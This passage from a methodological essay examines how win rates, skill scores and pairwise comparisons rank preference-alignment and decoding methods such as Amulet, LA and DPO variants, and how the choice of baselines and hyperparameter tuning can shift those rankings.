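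Dividing each model's error by the baseline's removes the units. With a geometric mean, halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out, whereas the ordinary average of ½ and 2 is 1.25. Each ratio is also limited to between 0.01 and 100 so that one very bad result can't dominate. As long as no ratio hits those limits, the ranking is the same whichever model is the baseline.

A model's mean win rate and skill score can give quite different impressions of it. In tests of probabilistic forecasts, a statistical method called AutoETS had a mean win rate of 33.0%, just above the 31.8% of LightGBM, which uses decision trees. But AutoETS had a skill score of −26.8%, meaning that its errors were typically 27% larger than those of a baseline that repeats the previous season's values. LightGBM's skill score was 21.0%. AutoETS was probably adequate on most tasks and terrible on a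 few, and a terrible result counts the same as a narrow defeat in a win rate.

Ratios suit errors because zero means a perfect forecast. They suit reward-model scores much less well because a score of zero has no fixed meaning. They can still be informative when scores are positive and the scale starts at a sensible point. In the invented table, C's arithmetic mean score is 7% higher than B's, but the geometric mean of its ratios to B is only 1.02. Most of C's lead in the arithmetic mean depends on one very good cell offsetting two poor ones.

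Different rules for combining the cells often agree. Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, compared 18 ways of training image models on 19 tasks. They found that more complex ways of combining the results didn't change the models' relative performance, so they kept the mean. Their scores were all accuracies, which makes averaging easier to defend. Anyone with every score in a spreadsheet can run the same check in a few minutes.

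### How much each cell counts

All these rules average over cells, and so far every cell has had the same weight. Equal weights keep Amulet's grid balanced, because each model, dataset and preference appears in exactly 16 cells. Averaging within each model first, and then across the four models, would give the same 75%.

When some parts of a grid have many more cells than others, the choice of weights can change the combined ranking. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for correcting the probabilities that classifiers attach to their predictions, on nearly 2,000 combinations of dataset and model. Its combined ranking for yes-or-no classification averages the win rates from three collections, which contain 832, 314 and 13 combinations. Each of the 13, all from computer vision, therefore counts 64 times as much as each of the 832. Weighting every combination equally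 would not be neutral either, because vision would then have almost no effect on the ranking.

Shchur and colleagues had a similar problem, with far more tasks from energy and retail than from some other fields. When they recalculated their results with equal weight for each of seven fields, the ranking stayed nearly the same. If the ranking had changed much, readers would have needed to decide which fields they cared about before using it.

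### Combining preferences within a prompt

Some studies combine results before computing the cells. Jang and colleagues gave each simulated user three preferences, on expertise, informativeness and style. One user might want a concise, friendly answer that a schoolchild could understand. Each preference had two opposite options, which made eight kinds of user. Each kind compared answers to the same 50 prompts, giving 400 comparisons for each pair of methods.

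The judge compared the two answers on each wish separately. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the sign of the total decided the prompt. The final figure was

win rate = wins / (wins + losses)

with tied prompts left out.

This rule loses information in two ways. First, an answer that is friendlier and simpler than the other answer but much too long scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so it gets the same full win as an answer that is better in all three ways, even though the user asked for concision. Second, dropping ties can make a rare difference look common. If one method won 30 of 400 comparisons, lost 20 and tied 350, its win rate would be 60%. Counting each tie as half a win would make it about 51%.

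Jang and colleagues averaged these win rates over each method's five opponents. With GPT-4 as the judge, their own method had the highest average, 55.2%. It trains a separate model for each preference and merges the ones a user needs. With human judges, a rival method that trains one model on all the combinations of preferences came first with 58.7%, and their method came second with 55.3%. The averaging rule was the same both times, so it can't explain why the winner changed.

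### Using second and third places to predict the winner

Painsky starts from a different question: how likely is each method to come first on a new dataset? The obvious estimate is the share of datasets it has already won, which is the share of best cells. He argues that this wastes information, because a method that keeps coming second may well win next time. His estimate gives some weight to the lower places:

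estimated chance of winning = w₁ × (share of first places) + w₂ × (share of second places) + …

The weights add up to 1, and the share of best cells is the special case where w₁ is 1 and the rest are zero. If the tie in cell 4 counts as half a first place and half a second place, A has 40% of the first places and none of the second places in the invented table, while B has 30% of the first places and 70% of the second places. If only first and second places have weight, B overtakes A when second places get more than an eighth of it.

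Painsky uses the data to choose the weights. He leaves out one dataset at a time, uses the rest to estimate each method's chance of winning on it, and picks the weights that give the actual winners the highest probability overall. On TabZilla, a collection of difficult tabular datasets, CatBoost and XGBoost had won equally often, but XGBoost had come second 16 times and CatBoost only five. The new estimate gave XGBoost a 28% chance of winning and CatBoost 24%.

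He also tested the estimates on held-out data. On TabZilla, their error was 1.78, compared with 1.86 for simple win-counting. In two larger studies the improvement was smaller, from 2.45 to 2.42 and from 3.34 to 3.32, and the last improvement could easily be chance (p = 0.07). Simple win-counting does nearly as well when there are many datasets or one method clearly dominates.

Second places also may not be good evidence in a grid like Amulet's. LA comes second in most cells, largely because it is a close relative of Amulet, which comes first. Whatever makes a new cell good for LA may make it good for Amulet too, in which case LA would come second again. Painsky considers the extreme case of a method that always finishes second when working out the safest weights to fix in advance. For a rule that uses first and second places, the safe weight on second places is 1/(2n + 2), where n is the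 number of datasets. With 64 independent cells, that weight would be less than 1%, and the estimate would be almost identical to the share of cells where the method is best.

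## How the set of competitors changes the figure

A method's share of best cells depends on which other methods are in the table. If a strong rival is missing, the method wins the cells where only that rival would have beaten it, even though its own scores haven't changed. Amulet's table shows how large this effect can be.

### Deleting methods from Amulet's table

These counts are recomputed from the printed scores. Each row describes the method that comes first in the most cells for that row's set of competitors.

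| Methods in the table | Leading method | Alone in first place | Tied for first | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Amulet | 45 | 3 | 16 |
| All except LA | Amulet | 53 | 5 | 6 |
| All except Amulet | LA | 56 | 7 | 1 |
| Only Amulet and LA | Amulet | 45 | 3 | 16 |
| Only Base, Pref and BS16 | BS16 | 35 | 26 | 3 |

When LA is removed from the comparison, Amulet is alone in first place in 83% of cells, or 91% if ties count. The change is much larger for LA. Zhang and colleagues report that LA was best in 20% of cells, but it is alone in first place in 88% when Amulet is removed. Even BS16, with a published share of 3%, leads in 55% of cells when its only competitors are Base and Pref.

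If Gao and colleagues had run this grid before Amulet existed, they could have reported a win rate of 88% for LA. A reader who later saw Amulet's 75% might conclude that LA was the better method, although Amulet beats LA in the direct comparison. The share of cells in which a method scores best isn't comparable between papers unless the competitors are the same, even if the models, datasets and scorer match.

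Removing Base, Pref and BS16 together changes none of Amulet's counts. These three methods fill most of the table but almost never come first, so they barely affect this measure.

### How often equal methods would win

Amulet's 75% win rate comes from a comparison that is much closer to a contest between two methods than to one between five. In the published count, Base, Pref and BS16 won only three cells between them, and Amulet and LA won the other 61. If Amulet and LA were equally good, each would win about half of those 61 cells, or 48% of the grid. Amulet's share is still well above 48%, but the gap is smaller than the one between 75% and the roughly 20% that each of five equally good methods would win.

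This matters most for the smaller breakdowns. With Qwen2-7B, Amulet's share of 56.2% is nearly three times the 20% that each of five equal methods would get. Against LA alone, it won nine of the 16 cells and lost seven, and a fair coin gives nine or more heads in 16 tosses about 40% of the time. For verbose answers, Zhang and colleagues write that a 50% win rate over all the baselines "demonstrates the effectiveness of our approach". Amulet beat LA in seven of the 16 cells for that preference, lost in eight and tied in one, which doesn't show that either method wins more often.

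### Weak baselines and the mean pairwise win rate

The mean pairwise win rate counts every competitor a method beats, so weak baselines affect it far more. Suppose a method is exactly level with one strong rival, beating it in half the cells, and always beats k weak baselines. Its win rate is then

mean pairwise win rate = (0.5 + k) / (1 + k)

| Weak baselines in the table | Mean pairwise win rate | Share of best cells |
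|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 9 | 95% | 50% |

The method is no better than its rival in any of these rows. An author could get a mean pairwise win rate of 95% by adding eight or nine baselines that nobody would use.

Amulet's table has one strong rival, LA, and three weak baselines. Amulet's mean pairwise win rate of 86.5% does not show that it dominates all four, because a method that won only half its comparisons with LA and always beat the other three would average 87.5%.

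Including weak baselines also narrows the gap between the top two methods, because both beat those baselines nearly every time. Amulet has 86.5% and LA has 78.7% when the table includes all five methods, a gap of about 8 points. The gap grows to 45 points when only those two are compared, with Amulet at 72.7% and LA at 27.3%. Ties count as half a win in all these figures.

LA wins 95.8% of its comparisons with the weak baselines (Base, Pref and BS16), while Amulet wins 91.1%. Amulet loses more because it occasionally does badly, as with verbose answers from Qwen2-7B, where it finished last or tied for last on three of the four datasets. Each weak baseline in the table therefore helps LA's overall win rate slightly more than Amulet's.

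### How a losing method can change the winner

A new competitor can even reverse the order of two methods without beating both of them in any cell. Suppose method X beats method Y in three of five cells, and someone then adds method Z, which finishes as follows.

| Place | Cells 1–3 | Cells 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | X | Y |
| Second | Y | Z |
| Third | Z | X |

Before Z joined, X had a mean pairwise win rate of 60% and Y had 40%. With Z included, each method has ten comparisons. X beats Y three times and Z three times, so it stays at 60%. Y beats X twice and Z five times, so it rises to 70%. Y moves into first place although neither X nor Y has a new score and Z isn't best in any cell.

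This happens because Z is always just below Y, so it gives Y a win in every cell but gives X a win in only three. A smaller or weaker version of an existing competitor will often behave like Z. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* found that the top two models in HELM, davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the weaker Cohere Medium was in the ranking. Developers often release one model in several sizes, with similar strengths and weaknesses, so the paper considers this the normal case. It adds that a developer could abuse the rule by submitting many copies of a model, each with one wrong sentence added per test.

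Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, showed the same effect with methods that classify time series, such as recordings of heartbeats. They ranked the methods by average rank over 108 datasets, which always gives the same order as mean pairwise win rate. InceptionTime, a deep-learning method, ranked above DrCIF when the table included ResNet, a weaker deep-learning method. When they replaced ResNet with a weaker method related to DrCIF, DrCIF moved ahead. They then made weakened versions of DrCIF and another strong method, TS-CHIEF, and could rank either one above the other by choosing which weakened version to include.

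Amulet's grid can be manipulated in both directions too. The last two rows of this table add invented methods to the five real ones.

| Methods added | Amulet | LA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 78.7% |
| One version of Amulet that scores 0.01 lower in every cell | 89.2% | 70.0% |
| Six methods with the same scores as BS16 | 86.6% | 87.3% |

Adding a slightly weakened version of Amulet to the table would more than double the gap between Amulet and LA. This could happen without any intent to mislead, because many papers test versions of the new method with one component removed. Adding six more baselines like BS16 would put LA in first place. That could also happen without any intent to mislead, if someone tested beam search with several different numbers of beams and got nearly the same results.

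Amulet's share of best cells would stay at 75% in the second row, since the weakened version always scores below the original.

### Near-copies split the wins

The share of best cells has the opposite weakness. Competitors that never win don't affect it, but a strong competitor that resembles the leader can take many of the leader's wins. In the five-cell example, X is best in three cells and Y in two. If we add an exact copy of X and split each tie equally, X and its copy get 30% each and Y comes first with 40%. Two similar candidates can split the vote in an election in the same way.

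If Zhang and colleagues had entered Amulet twice, with two settings that gave nearly identical scores, its share would have fallen from 75% to about 37%, while LA's would have stayed at about 20%. Under mean pairwise win rate, the duplicate would have increased Amulet's lead over LA from 8 points to 11, because LA would have been compared with its strongest competitor twice.

LA's published 20% is partly due to this kind of splitting, because LA is closely related to Amulet and tends to do well in the same cells.

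### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

These reversals all violate a principle from voting theory called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires the order of two candidates to depend only on how the voters rank those two against each other. If X is ahead of Y, adding a new candidate Z must not put Y ahead of X, wherever Z itself finishes.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (this is a different Zhang), apply the principle to benchmarks by treating each test as a voter and each model as a candidate. They adapt a theorem that Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. If a benchmark uses only the order of the models on each test, no rule for combining those orders can meet all of these conditions:

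- No single test always decides the overall ranking.
- If one model beats another on every test, it also ranks above it overall.
- The overall order of two models doesn't depend on which other models take part.
- The rule produces a proper ranking for every possible combination of results.

Mean pairwise win rate fails the third condition. Pairwise majority meets the third but fails the fourth, because it can produce a cycle. The mean score isn't subject to the theorem, since it uses the scores themselves. Adding or removing a method never changes the order of two other methods' mean scores.

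The theorem proves only that adding models can change the order of the others. To measure how much this happens in practice, Zhang and Hardt took 11 benchmarks that rank models by win rate. For each one, they kept the top fifth of the models and searched the rest for the group that would most change the order of these leading models when added. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one leading model could move by half the length of the ranking or more. They also measured the share of pairs of leading models whose order was reversed, which was highest, at about 40%, on a benchmark for image generators.

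These are worst cases that an algorithm searched for, so they don't show how often an ordinary new competitor would have such an effect. Seven of the 11 benchmarks contained only 26 models, so the top fifth is about five models, and moving by half the length of that ranking means moving two places. A two-place move still matters if it takes a model into or out of first place.

They also measured how much the tests on each benchmark disagreed, on a scale from 0, where every test ranks the models identically, to 1, where the rankings look random. Benchmarks with more disagreement tended to be less stable (correlations of 0.61 and 0.50 with their two measures of instability). Adding a competitor can change the order of two models only if the tests disagree about which is better. If X beats Y on every test, X also beats every competitor that Y beats, so no addition can put Y ahead. Researchers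 who test a method on a wide range of models and preferences learn more about it, but they also make its ranking depend more on the choice of competitors.

By the same formula, the disagreement in Amulet's grid is about 0.28 (recomputed, without a correction for ties). That is fairly low, mostly because Base ranks last and Pref near the bottom in nearly every cell. Disagreement is higher about which of the top two is better.

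Mean pairwise win rate is sensitive to the choice of competitors, but it is much harder to manipulate by training a model on the test questions than the mean score or pairwise majority. Those two rules stay stable when competitors join or leave. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would need to train on to reach first place. On a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under mean pairwise win rate, 13 under the mean score and 12 under pairwise majority. For a table in a research paper, though, the choice of competitors is the more obvious concern, because the researchers proposing the new method make that choice themselves.

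### Reporting each pair separately

The most direct solution is to report how the new method did against each competitor separately. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose a table called the Multiple Comparison Matrix that does this. For each pair of methods, it gives the mean difference in score, the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and a p-value from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences consistently favor one method. None of these figures changes when another method is added to the table.

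A full matrix for five methods has ten pairs, and one for 20 methods has 190. A paper that introduces a new method can print only the rows that matter for its claims. Here are the rows for Amulet and LA, recomputed from the main table without the p-values. Each entry gives wins, ties and losses, then the mean margin.

| Method | Against LA | Against BS16 | Against Pref | Against Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
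| Amulet | 45 / 3 / 16 (+0.030) | 53 / 5 / 6 (+0.066) | 57 / 4 / 3 (+0.077) | 59 / 3 / 2 (+0.093) |
| LA | – | 56 / 7 / 1 (+0.036) | 61 / 2 / 1 (+0.047) | 62 / 1 / 1 (+0.063) |

This table is more informative than the shares of 75% and 20%. LA beats the three weaker methods more reliably than Amulet does, but Amulet beats them by larger margins. Someone who uses only a preference prompt could switch to LA with very little risk of a lower average score, or to Amulet for a bigger average gain but a few more losses.

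Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues also advise against the usual correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers normally require stronger evidence for each pair as the number of pairs grows, because some differences will look significant by chance. The popular Holm correction sets its thresholds using the p-values of all the pairs, so whether two competitors differ significantly again depends on the others. In one test, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues took four strong classifiers and added every possible group of four others from a pool of 19. The 3,876 groups produced four different sets of conclusions about which of the original classifiers differed significantly, and each set held for fewer than half of the groups. Without any correction, a large matrix will probably contain some false discoveries, but Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues accept this risk because they think it's more important that two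 studies with the same evidence about a pair reach the same conclusion.

The main drawback of relying on pairwise results is that they may not add up to a ranking. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found a real example in HELM's results for formal logic questions when they compared three models on accuracy, speed and length of output. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Each model beat one of the others on two of the three measures and lost to the other in the same way, so there was no overall winner.

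Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of three measures and found cycles like this in 51 of 57 subjects. More accurate models are often slower, so cycles are probably less common in grids like Amulet's, where every cell uses the same kind of score. Averaging the ranks would avoid the cycles, but adding one model could again change the order of others, which Gordienko and colleagues found in 44 of the 57 subjects. On questions about world history, for instance, Claude-3-Opus fell from third to fifth when they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the ranking but faster than Claude-3-Opus.

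They also show that cycles can't occur if, for example, the models can be placed along a line so that every measure has a single best point and ranks models steadily lower on either side of it. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues sort the methods in their matrix by mean score, which always gives a definite order but may contradict some of the pairwise counts. In Amulet's grid, the five methods have the same order by pairwise counts as by mean score. When pairwise results form a cycle, any ranking contradicts at least one of them, so authors who still want to name a winner have to decide which cells matter most.

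## Choosing baselines and tuning them equally

A comparison can be unfair even when the table includes all the right baselines. Most alignment methods have settings, such as the β in DPO's loss or the size of LA's step, and a method with poor settings loses comparisons it could have won. Authors have usually spent months tuning their own method, but they may run a baseline only once, with the default settings in its code.

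*Weak Baselines and Reporting Biases Lead to Overoptimism in Machine Learning for Fluid-Related Partial Differential Equations* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of the 76 that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. For alignment methods, the best evidence comes from studies in which one group reruns many methods under the same conditions.

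### Eight training methods with a similar search

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared DPO with seven other methods that train directly on preferred and rejected answers. Six of the eight normally start from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, which is training on examples of good answers. The other two, ORPO and ASFT, do both kinds of training at once and have no β. The researchers gave all eight the same supervised stage and a β, then tried at least six values of β for each method and, with a few exceptions, four learning rates (how far each update moves the model).

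These changes had large effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, the original ORPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Adding a separate supervised stage raised ORPO's win rate to 24.1%. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, tuning β instead of leaving it at 1 added 7 points to ORPO's win rate and 43.4 points to ASFT's. With every method at its best settings, win rates on that test ranged only from 87.2% to 92.6%, so testing ASFT only at β = 1 would have made it look far worse than it is.

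The best β changes with the model and the data, so a single default can't replace this search. These are the values that worked best.

| Model and training data | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, general chat | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general chat | 0.003 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B, general chat | 0.005 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

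One difference remained after tuning, between pairwise and pointwise methods. The pairwise methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) train the model to score the preferred answer above the rejected one, while the other four methods are pointwise and push each answer's score up or down separately. On ArenaHard, a benchmark with an LLM judge, the pairwise methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5% with Llama-3.1-8B, and the pointwise ones between 13.5% and 17.3%. Of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, this one gives the largest gap, which would happen by chance about 1.4% of the time. The same division appeared with Mistral-7B, but the results for the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed.

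The differences within the pairwise group were small. SimPO scored 21.5% and DPO 19.0%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. So a well-tuned DPO is close to the best of these methods, and it's the baseline a new method most needs to beat.

The search wasn't perfectly equal. With Llama-3.1-8B, the ranges that Gorbatovski and colleagues list allow 36 combinations of β and learning rate for the pointwise method NCA, 18 for DPO and only seven for SimPO. But SimPO still scored highest on ArenaHard and NCA was among the lowest, so extra searching can't explain the gap between pairwise and pointwise methods. They also appear to have picked the best settings using the same benchmark scores that they report, which inflates every method's score a little. As a check, they averaged each method's three best configurations, and with Llama-3.1-8B every pairwise method still scored higher than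 every pointwise one.

### Twenty variants with default settings

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, the study of 20 DPO variants described earlier, instead left each method at its default settings. Its author, Xiaoyi Li, argues that most people use these methods this way and that a separate search for each variant would be impractical. Li's whole study took about 235 GPU-hours, or roughly $705, while Gorbatovski and colleagues used 651 GPU-days, or about 15,600 GPU-hours.

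Eleven of the 19 alternatives had a higher average than plain DPO, but none of the gains was significant. ORPO's gain was the largest, with a p-value of 0.013, but correcting for 19 comparisons lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse.

Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO, but the experiment was too noisy to rule out useful gains over it. If two methods each have DPO's standard deviation of 2.27 points between runs, their averages over five runs must differ by about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold (recomputed). Li states that five runs gave an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, which is inconsistent with standard deviations this large.

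Later results in the same study support the opposite conclusion. Li found a bug that made training runs with supposedly different data orders use the same one, so many repeated runs were identical. After fixing it, he retrained five methods three times each. IPO now averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, with standard deviations of only 0.22 and 0.61. That difference would pass an ordinary significance test (p ≈ 0.01, recomputed).

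SimPO's poor result may also come from its settings. Besides β, SimPO has a setting called γ, which determines how far apart the two answers' scores should be. Gorbatovski and colleagues mostly kept γ at half of β, as SimPO's creators recommend. Li lists a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, which makes γ five times β. That β is also well below the values that worked best in the table above.

With the same settings, SimPO went from the worst of the five methods at 1.5 billion parameters (38.7%) to the best at 7 billion (85.8%), while supervised fine-tuning went from first to last. Li attributes this reversal to model size, but each method effectively had only one training run at 7 billion parameters, and answer format explains much of the gap between SimPO and supervised fine-tuning at that size. The main score accepts only answers in the required format. Under a looser rule for finding the answer in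 the text, SimPO drops 4.9 points and supervised fine-tuning gains 3.9, so SimPO's lead shrinks from 9.4 points to about 0.6 (recomputed).

Papers about new preference losses should probably also include supervised fine-tuning as a baseline. On school mathematics, where each problem has a correct solution to imitate, it reached 54.4% at 1.5 billion parameters, ahead of DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO, and took the least compute to train. Only a reinforcement-learning method that generates new solutions during training did better, with 58.0%. On MATH, which has harder problems, all five methods that Li compared were within 0.54 points of each other, which is less than the standard error of a single score.

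### What a new variant has to show

Li compares his result with a 2018 study of GANs, an earlier kind of image generator. Researchers had proposed many GAN variants, but Lucic and colleagues found that most didn't outperform the original in a controlled test. Anyone who claims a gain over DPO now has to show that the gain isn't noise and that they tuned DPO well.

Repeated training runs help show whether a gain is noise, but not whether it comes from unequal tuning. The gain of about 4 points in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, discussed earlier, is roughly ten times its standard error over three runs, so it is unlikely to come from luck in training. But three runs of DPO with the same poorly chosen β would also give similar results. In the summary test of Gorbatovski and colleagues, β alone changed ORPO's result by more than 4 points. To address the objection about tuning,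 a paper proposing a new variant has to report DPO's scores at several values of β and several learning rates, and compare its method with the best of them.

This needn't take 651 GPU-days. In that study one training run took one to two GPU-days, so trying 24 combinations of β and learning rate for DPO and 24 for the new method would take between 48 and 96 GPU-days. It makes sense to tune DPO this carefully before other baselines, since beating other variants shows little if the new method can't beat a well-tuned DPO.

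### How far a preference prompt gets

For methods that act during generation, the simplest serious baseline is the preference prompt alone. In Amulet's table, its mean score is only 0.016 above Base.

It does much better in a test in *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method, also called MATO, is designed to satisfy several preferences at once by giving more weight to whichever one the answer has neglected so far. The test used 945 questions, each with four preferences, and GPT-4o scored the answer on each preference from 1 to 5. An answer succeeded if it scored at least 3 on all four. CoS and OPAD are other methods that act during generation.

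| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model alone | 14% | 21% | 43% | 34% |
| Preference prompt | 19% | 31% | 70% | 66% |
| LA | 24% | 37% | 72% | 64% |
| CoS | 19% | 17% | 66% | 52% |
| Amulet | 12% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| OPAD | 25% | 36% | 74% | 68% |
| MATO | 27% | 39% | 75% | 73% |

On the two 8-billion-parameter models, the prompt alone provides more than 80% of MATO's improvement, but on the smallest model it provides less than half. LA does better than the prompt on three of the four models and slightly worse on Llama-3.1-8B. For a model that follows instructions well, the prompt is therefore a strong competitor, and another method's few extra points may not justify the extra work of using it.

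Amulet does worse than the prompt on all four models, and on three of them it does worse than the model given no preferences. One of the three is Llama-3.1-8B, on which Zhang and colleagues found Amulet best in all 16 cells.

This shows how much a method's standing can depend on who runs the comparison and for what purpose. It doesn't prove the original table was wrong, because Luo and colleagues were promoting a rival method, used a different scorer, and gave Amulet four preferences at a time, while Zhang and colleagues had tested it with one.

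The wording of the prompt is also a setting, and Zhang and colleagues used only one short sentence for each preference. A prompt that explained what the user wanted from a long answer, such as examples and background, might score higher. It might also help LA and Amulet, which both amplify the prompt's effect. The fairest approach is to try the same wordings with every method and use the one that works best for each.

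### Best-of-N sampling and the cost of an answer

Another obvious competitor is best-of-N sampling, in which the model generates several answers to the same prompt and a scorer picks the best. Amulet's table doesn't include it. BS16, the beam search baseline, also considers several candidates, but it ranks them by their probability under the model and doesn't check how well they fit the user's preference.

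Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, tested how much best-of-N could improve results on personalized writing tasks. They generated many answers with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how closely each one matched the words the user had actually written. When they picked answers by this measure, results kept improving as N grew, so the model was producing well-matched answers. But when they used general reward models to pick, the gains levelled off almost immediately. The four reward models they tested included ArmoRM, the scorer in Amulet's main table.

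Best-of-N is therefore only as good as its selector. Ma and colleagues trained a small selector that reads the language model's internal states, and it beat all four general reward models on all nine datasets. But they trained it on text written by real users, which a comparison like Amulet's doesn't have. Imitation of a person's style is also harder to judge than concision, for which picking the shortest adequate answer might work well enough.

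To compare best-of-N fairly with another method, we have to decide how large N can be. Zhang and colleagues measured each method's time per token when running Llama-2-7B-Chat on one graphics card.

| Method | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|
| Base | 21.33 |
| Pref | 21.46 |
| BS16 | 37.17 |
| LA | 101.29 |
| Amulet | 112.81 |

The same model with a preference prompt could write five answers in the time Amulet takes to write one. That ratio overstates the time Amulet needs, because Zhang and colleagues ran Base, Pref and beam search with an optimized library but ran LA and Amulet without similar optimizations. LA and Amulet both need the model's probabilities with and without the preference prompt, so a well-optimized version of either might take about twice as long as Pref. Selecting an answer also takes time. Ma and colleagues found that scoring a set of candidates with an 8-billion-parameter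 reward model took about as long as generating them. A reasonable N is therefore between one and five, depending on the code and the selector.

Even five answers could change the table. If the scores of different answers to the same prompt are roughly normally distributed, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.07, that would be a gain of 0.08, about the same as Amulet's average lead over Pref. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the gain would be less than 0.04, smaller than LA's lead. The printed averages don't show which standard deviation is closer to the truth, so finding out would require running the test.

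A comparison that includes best-of-N should use one reward model to pick the answers and another to score them. If ArmoRM did both, best-of-N would gain from ArmoRM's mistakes as well as from better answers.

### Amulet's four settings control one number

LA is the only strong rival in Amulet's table, so it matters a great deal whether LA had good settings. The two methods are even more closely related than they look. For each token, let D be the change that the preference prompt makes to the logarithm of its probability:

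D = log p(Pref) − log p(Base)

Amulet starts from Pref and adds some multiple of D in every round. Working through the equations of Zhang and colleagues, the result after any number of rounds is

log p(Amulet) = log p(Pref) + c × D + constant

The constant only makes the probabilities add up to one. The strength c is the same for every token and depends only on Amulet's four settings: the number of rounds, the learning rate and two weights, α and λ. With the settings Zhang and colleagues chose, c is 0.95 after one round and 1.46 after two. After 60 rounds, the number used in their timing test, it is about 4.6. In the invented example with "Paris" and "Well", a c of 4.6 would give "Paris" a probability of 0.98, compared with 0.40 under Pref.

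Zhang and colleagues describe LA as a linear update of the model's logits, the raw scores that become probabilities. If LA also adds a multiple of D, a single LA step of the right size would give the same result as Amulet's 60 iterations. The match would be only approximate if LA scales its steps differently from one token to the next. Still, it's quite possible that much of Amulet's lead over LA comes from moving the logits further in the same direction, and that LA with a larger step would close most of the gap.

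Their own tests of the number of iterations fit this explanation. Scores rose sharply between 0 and 20 iterations, usually peaked between 40 and 80, and then declined. Using 40 to 80 iterations corresponds to a strength of about 4.2 to 4.9.

It may also explain why Amulet did so badly in Luo and colleagues' test. Four detailed preferences probably change the model's probabilities more than one short instruction does. A strength that worked well for "creative" could then change the answer too much and make it worse.

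### Tuning on a cell of the grid

Zhang and colleagues chose Amulet's learning rate by trying ten values from 2 to 20, and α and λ by trying ten values of each. They ran these searches on Llama-3.1-8B, Truthful QA and the creative preference, using the same reward-model score as in the main table. That combination is one of the 64 cells, so Amulet was tuned on part of its own test. They describe no similar search for LA and say only that they used its original open-source version.

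Excluding the tuned cell would lower Amulet's share of best cells only from 75% to 74.6%. But the settings chosen for that cell probably also suit similar cells, and 36 others share its model, dataset or preference. The counts below are recomputed from the printed scores.

| Cells | Amulet alone in first place | Tied for first | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tuned cell and the 36 that share something with it | 31 | 1 | 5 |
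| The 27 that share nothing with it | 14 | 2 | 11 |

Amulet's share is 86% in the first row and 59% in the second, even if we count ties as wins. Its average lead over LA is 0.006 in the 27 unrelated cells, compared with 0.030 over the whole grid. The 0.006 lead is very small, given that Amulet's settings were chosen for this kind of test and LA apparently had no search.

The tuning may not be the reason for the difference, because LA also does unusually well on Llama-3.1-8B. Its average lead over Pref is 0.072 on that model and 0.038 on the other three (recomputed). Perhaps any method that amplifies the prompt works better on Llama-3.1-8B. Repeating Amulet's search on another model, such as Qwen2-7B, would help separate the two explanations by showing whether Amulet's advantage shifts to that model.

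### A fairer search

Authors can avoid most of these problems by choosing settings for every method in the same way, on questions they don't use in the final test. For a grid like Amulet's, they could set aside 25 questions from each dataset and try ten settings of each method with all four models and all four preferences. The settings would be ten strengths for Amulet, ten step sizes for LA and ten wordings for Pref. Each setting would produce 1,600 answers, enough to average out most of the noise, and they would keep the setting with the highest average across the grid. This search would take 16,000 answers per method, about 16% of the 103,040 that the main test requires.

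Tuning methods equally can mean trying the same number of configurations for each or giving each the same amount of computing time. The number of configurations is easier to report, but it favors methods with only one hyperparameter, since ten tries cover one hyperparameter well and four badly. I would not correct for this by giving a complicated method more tries, because its users will face the same difficulty.

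Using default settings, as Li did, is defensible because many people will never tune anything. But then the new method needs defaults too, and they have to be fixed before anyone looks at the grid. Comparing a tuned new method with untuned rivals doesn't show which method is best when tuned or which is best with default settings.

Authors should also report how long each method takes to run, next to its score. Zhang and colleagues left RAIN, in which the model repeatedly checks and corrects its own answer, out of their main comparison because it took 1,932.5 milliseconds per token, 17 times as long as Amulet. That is a sensible reason to exclude a method, and readers can judge the decision for themselves because the paper gives the time.

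## Choosing the models, datasets and preferences

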